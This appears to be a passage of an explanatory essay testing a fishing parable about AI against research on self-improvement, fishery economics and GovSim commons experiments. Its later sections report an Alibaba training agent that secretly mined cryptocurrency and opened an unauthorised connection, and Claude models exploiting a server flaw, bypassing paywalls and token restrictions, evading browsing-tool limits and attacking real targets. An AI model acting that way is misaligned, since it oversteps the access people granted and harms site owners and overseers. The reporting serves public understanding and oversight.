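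Only Anthropic knows what the model trained on, so outsiders cannot check this explanation, but it is plausible. A security hole is a kind of programming mistake, so a model with a lot of practice finding and fixing mistakes has learned most of what it needs to exploit one. Hacking is therefore much closer to what Anthropic was teaching than evolutionary theory is to fishing. Raskin's wording had also improved since 2023. He now credited the ability to the training and did not say that the model had taught itself.

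### AI improving AI

Raskin's claim that models could write their own training data rested on *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang et al., 2022). The researchers gave PaLM questions without the answers and had it work through each one many times. They then fine-tuned the model on the lines of reasoning that led to its most common answer. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Of the examples in the talk, this comes closest to a model teaching itself, because no person marked the answers. But people wrote the questions and designed the procedure, and a majority vote helps only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. When its most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the error. A single gain of this kind is also not evidence for the "double exponential" that Raskin expected.

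By 2026 the question had become whether AI speeds up the research that produces new models. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help is offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred as the work became harder. If they conflict, the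 October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, whereas the later statement is a remark in an interview. Either way, "AI makes stronger AI" describes the industry much better now than it did in 2023, though people still direct most of the work.

### Learning without data, and choosing to learn

Models do learn skills that nobody set out to teach them, but there is much less evidence that they learn without relevant data. PaLM needed Persian text and GPT-3 needed the chemists' measurements. The best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered the board game Go purely by playing against itself millions of times. Raskin mentioned its predecessor, AlphaGo, a few minutes after the parable, but AlphaGo first trained on games by human experts. Self-play works because the rules of Go determine who has won, so every game provides reliable feedback. Programming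 and mathematics offer similar checks, since a computer can run code or verify a proof. Oceanography mostly lacks such checks, because a model can generate any number of theories about ocean currents, but somebody has to measure the water to find out which are right.

None of the talk's examples shows a model choosing what to learn. Mitchell's objection to Murphy's word "decided" still holds for a model's main training. She has since made the point more broadly in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, contrasting people, who are "active seekers of information", with language models, which passively predict the next token.

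That contrast is less sharp when a model works as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. An agent in 2026 that is asked to plan a fishing season may well look up spawning grounds and sea temperatures without anyone suggesting it. This is closer to Raskin's picture than anything that existed when he gave the talk. But the agent does this research for a task that a person gave it. Its findings stay in its working notes, and the model itself doesn't learn from them unless engineers later use them as training data.

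## Whether an AI would fish the sea empty

Two different scenarios end with an empty sea. In one, a single system catches as much as it can and places no value on the fish that remain. In the other, several fishers share a stock, and none gains by holding back because the others will take whatever it leaves.

### The single fisher

Raskin's fisher closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a 2003 essay. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It isn't hostile to people, but it turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Limiting the number of paperclips might not prevent this. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make a million paperclips could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it might use endless resources to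 check.

The argument depends on the idea that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent. If they are, a machine could master biology and oceanography without caring about fish. Critics reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that nobody wanted the sea fished empty. It probably would, but understanding what people want is different from having that as a goal. A better objection, at least to applying the story to today's AI, is that companies train language models for many things at once, including following instructions and avoiding harm, rather than for a single goal, though the training is imperfect.

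Fish also differ from paperclips in that they breed. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to leave iron in the ground, but a machine whose goal was to catch as many fish as possible, for ever, would need to leave some to breed. It would be more likely to flood farmland for fish ponds than to let the fish die out.

### How much a sea can give

In a standard model of a fishery, the stock grows each year by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the tonnes of fish in the water, *K* is the most that the water can support, and *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce. The stock stops growing when it reaches *K*, because there is no spare food or space, and it grows slowly when few fish are left to breed. If *K* is 1,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4 a year, growth is fastest at 500 tonnes, where it equals *rK*/4, or 100 tonnes a year, which is the largest catch the stock can sustain.

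A constant catch of 120 tonnes a year is more than the stock can grow in a year at any size, so the stock must eventually collapse. Starting from a full sea, this takes about 26 years. When half the fish are gone, the stock is shrinking by only 20 tonnes a year, and a fisher who looked only at the catch would see nothing wrong. Someone who understands the model and wants the fish to last would catch 100 tonnes a year or slightly less, since a catch of exactly 100 leaves no margin for a bad year.

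A fisher therefore needs the sciences in Raskin's list to stop in time. Even evolutionary theory helps, because catching the biggest fish favours those that mature young and stay small.

But knowledge protects the fish only if the fisher has a reason to keep them. Suppose a system is told to land as many tonnes as possible in ten years, and fish left after that have no value. If nothing limits how fast it can fish, its best plan is to take 500 tonnes at once, which brings the stock to its most productive size. It then takes 100 tonnes a year for ten years and the last 500 tonnes on the final day. This yields 2,000 tonnes, twice as much as emptying the sea at the start. The system needs to know some biology to find this plan, which still drives the fish to extinction.

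### When extinction pays

Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed in 1973 that a sole owner with no deadline might also maximise profit by exterminating the stock. Catching the last animals has to be profitable, and the owner's discount rate has to be high enough compared with the stock's growth rate. The discount rate is how much less a sum is worth if it arrives a year later.

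Clark treats fish as an investment, comparing the young fish that a tonne left in the sea would produce with the interest the owner would earn by selling that tonne and banking the money. If fishing costs nothing and the price is constant, the owner in the example makes the most money by keeping a stock of (*K*/2)(1 − *δ*/*r*), where *δ* is the discount rate. At 5% a year, that means keeping about 438 tonnes and catching 98 a year. At 20%, the owner keeps 250 tonnes and catches 75. At 40% or more, money in the bank always earns more than fish left in the sea, so the most profitable stock is zero. By this reasoning, slow-breeding animals such as whales are in much greater danger than sardines.

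The other condition, that the last animals must be worth catching, protects many stocks in practice, because fish become harder to find as their numbers fall. But a fisher who can predict where the last shoals will gather can catch them easily. This is probably the strongest support for Raskin's sequence, in which learning leads to ruin, though it applies only to a fisher who already has a reason to take the last fish. Even then, the fisher would wipe out one valuable species, and emptying the sea would require every species to be worth catching down to the last fish.

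### Competing fishers

The competitive version is usually called the tragedy of the commons, a name the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave it in 1968. His example was a shared pasture, where a herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass.

Suppose five boats share the stock in the example when it stands at 500 tonnes, and each takes 20 tonnes a year. If all five raise their catch to 24, the total is 120 and the fish are gone in about 13 years. A boat that goes back to 20 on its own only delays the collapse by about two years, and it ends up with roughly 298 tonnes instead of the 309 it would have caught by staying at 24. If the other four boats hold to 20, a boat that takes 24 stays ahead of what it would have caught at 20 for about 41 years, even though there are no fish left for the last seven of them.

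A fish left in the water is worth little to a skipper who expects somebody else to catch it, even if every skipper in this fleet understands the arithmetic and wants the fish to last. That expectation has much the same effect as a very high discount rate in Clark's model.

The competitive story fits the 2023 talk much better than the paperclip story, which belongs with the "AGI apocalypse" that the speakers had set aside. Early in the talk, according to the transcript, Raskin said it was a rule of technology that a new source of power starts a race, and that "if you do not coordinate, the race will end in tragedy". The tragedy is not inevitable, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fishing communities that looked after shared waters with their own rules. Raskin now hopes for something similar between governments. He told Masters of Scale that governments would coordinate out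 of self-interest once their leaders saw that they were racing to build something they could not control.

### The GovSim lake

The closest direct test of the parable is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so a full lake refills completely if each agent takes 10 tons. If the stock drops below five tons, it never recovers. A run succeeds if the stock lasts twelve months.

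The researchers tested fifteen models on this lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in eight of its fifteen runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never succeeded, and several of them failed in the first month of every run. The five agents in those runs took an average of 20 tons each, which emptied the lake.

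Most of the models failed because they could not work out the consequences of their catches. The outcome resembles the parable, but this cause is nearly the opposite. The instructions did not push the agents towards greed, and a selfish agent that planned ahead would have left fish to breed. When the researchers asked the models to choose a catch without a group to deal with, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last longer, and the relationship was very close (an R² of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect).

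Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. Discussion also helped, since agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The newcomer reduced the success rate from 53.3% to 33.3%.

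### Newer models on the lake

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. On the standard 100-ton lake, the fishery lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. When the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, the share rose to 85%.

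These figures are averages over all eight models, and they are well above the best single model's score in 2024. The new scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because Rehm left out the pasture and the river and added a rule that an agent without seven tons of fish a round would eventually drop out. The eight models were also not the strongest of 2026, and other recent experiments used even older ones, such as GPT-4.1 in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The best current models would probably do better, since the 2024 models failed mostly because of poor calculation and foresight.

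The agents did much worse when Rehm tried a lake that shrank until it could no longer feed five fishers. The fishery lasted in only 20% of runs without laws and 25% with them. The agents often proposed expelling somebody, which would have reduced the catch, but then voted the proposals down. When the models were allowed to reason at greater length, the fishery lasted in 37.5% of runs. Nobody starved in eleven of those forty runs, and all eleven groups had reduced their membership.

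Other experiments suggest that how an agent reasons about the group matters as much as its knowledge. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents played GovSim without talking. Their total catch was 207 when each tried to predict what the others would do, and 400 when each worked out a fair division of labour from their shared situation. *Kant-Q* (2026) used a simple learning program instead of language models. The program judged each possible catch as if every agent would take the same amount. Each agent caught 120 tons over the year, the most that the lake can sustainably provide, although the program had no information about fish beyond the numbers in the game.

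### The Alibaba agent

GovSim's agents were allowed to catch as much as they liked, so their behavior isn't evidence that AI systems pursue a goal past the limits people set. Raskin offered an example of that in June 2026, when he told Masters of Scale that an AI in training at the Chinese company Alibaba had decided it needed more resources for its tasks. He said it had broken out and mined cryptocurrency to "buy itself more GPUs", the chips AI runs on, and was "only accidentally discovered".

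Much of this is accurate. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training mined cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either. The Alibaba team at first suspected an ordinary security breach, but the violations recurred over several training runs, at times when the agent was running code.

Raskin himself added the motive of buying GPUs, which the team's account of the incident does not mention. The account describes the behaviour as unnecessary for the agent's tasks. The agent diverted chips that the team had already provided, which left fewer for training. A firewall raised the alarm, as firewalls are meant to do, so the discovery was not an accident. Raskin had a point about the researchers, because they learned of the problem from the company's security systems and not from their own monitoring of the training.

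Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to "convergent instrumental goals", an idea Bostrom helped to develop. It holds that very different AI systems might all seek money, computing power and staying switched on, because these are useful for almost any purpose. The team similarly called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training. But it did not show that the agent had any plan for the proceeds, and without one the case is weak evidence for the theory. It is better evidence that training can produce harmful actions that nobody intended. The harm was higher costs and possible legal trouble, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers responded by tightening the model's restrictions. Unlike Raskin's fisher, the agent strayed from its task instead of pursuing it too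 far.

### Claude on real websites

Some Anthropic models have behaved more like the fisher. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude went too far on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

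A person who asks for some data presumably wants the AI to stop at a paywall, just as a person who asks for fish wants some left in the sea. The more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic had examined a month earlier resemble the fishing example even more closely. In those cases, it found, the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", even though they had taken offensive actions outside the intended limits. When researchers altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked. The models' single-mindedness was limited, however. In some cases they tried to stop the task, and they did not conceal what they had done or work with other agents.

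All of this falls far short of extinction. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the October cases to be minimal, and the models had no means of doing anything on the scale of emptying a sea. It is harder to judge how often such cases occur. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company investigated itself and did not say how many incidents it had found or how many records it had searched. Most of the cases came to light in a review that began in July 2026, after the models had acted. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.
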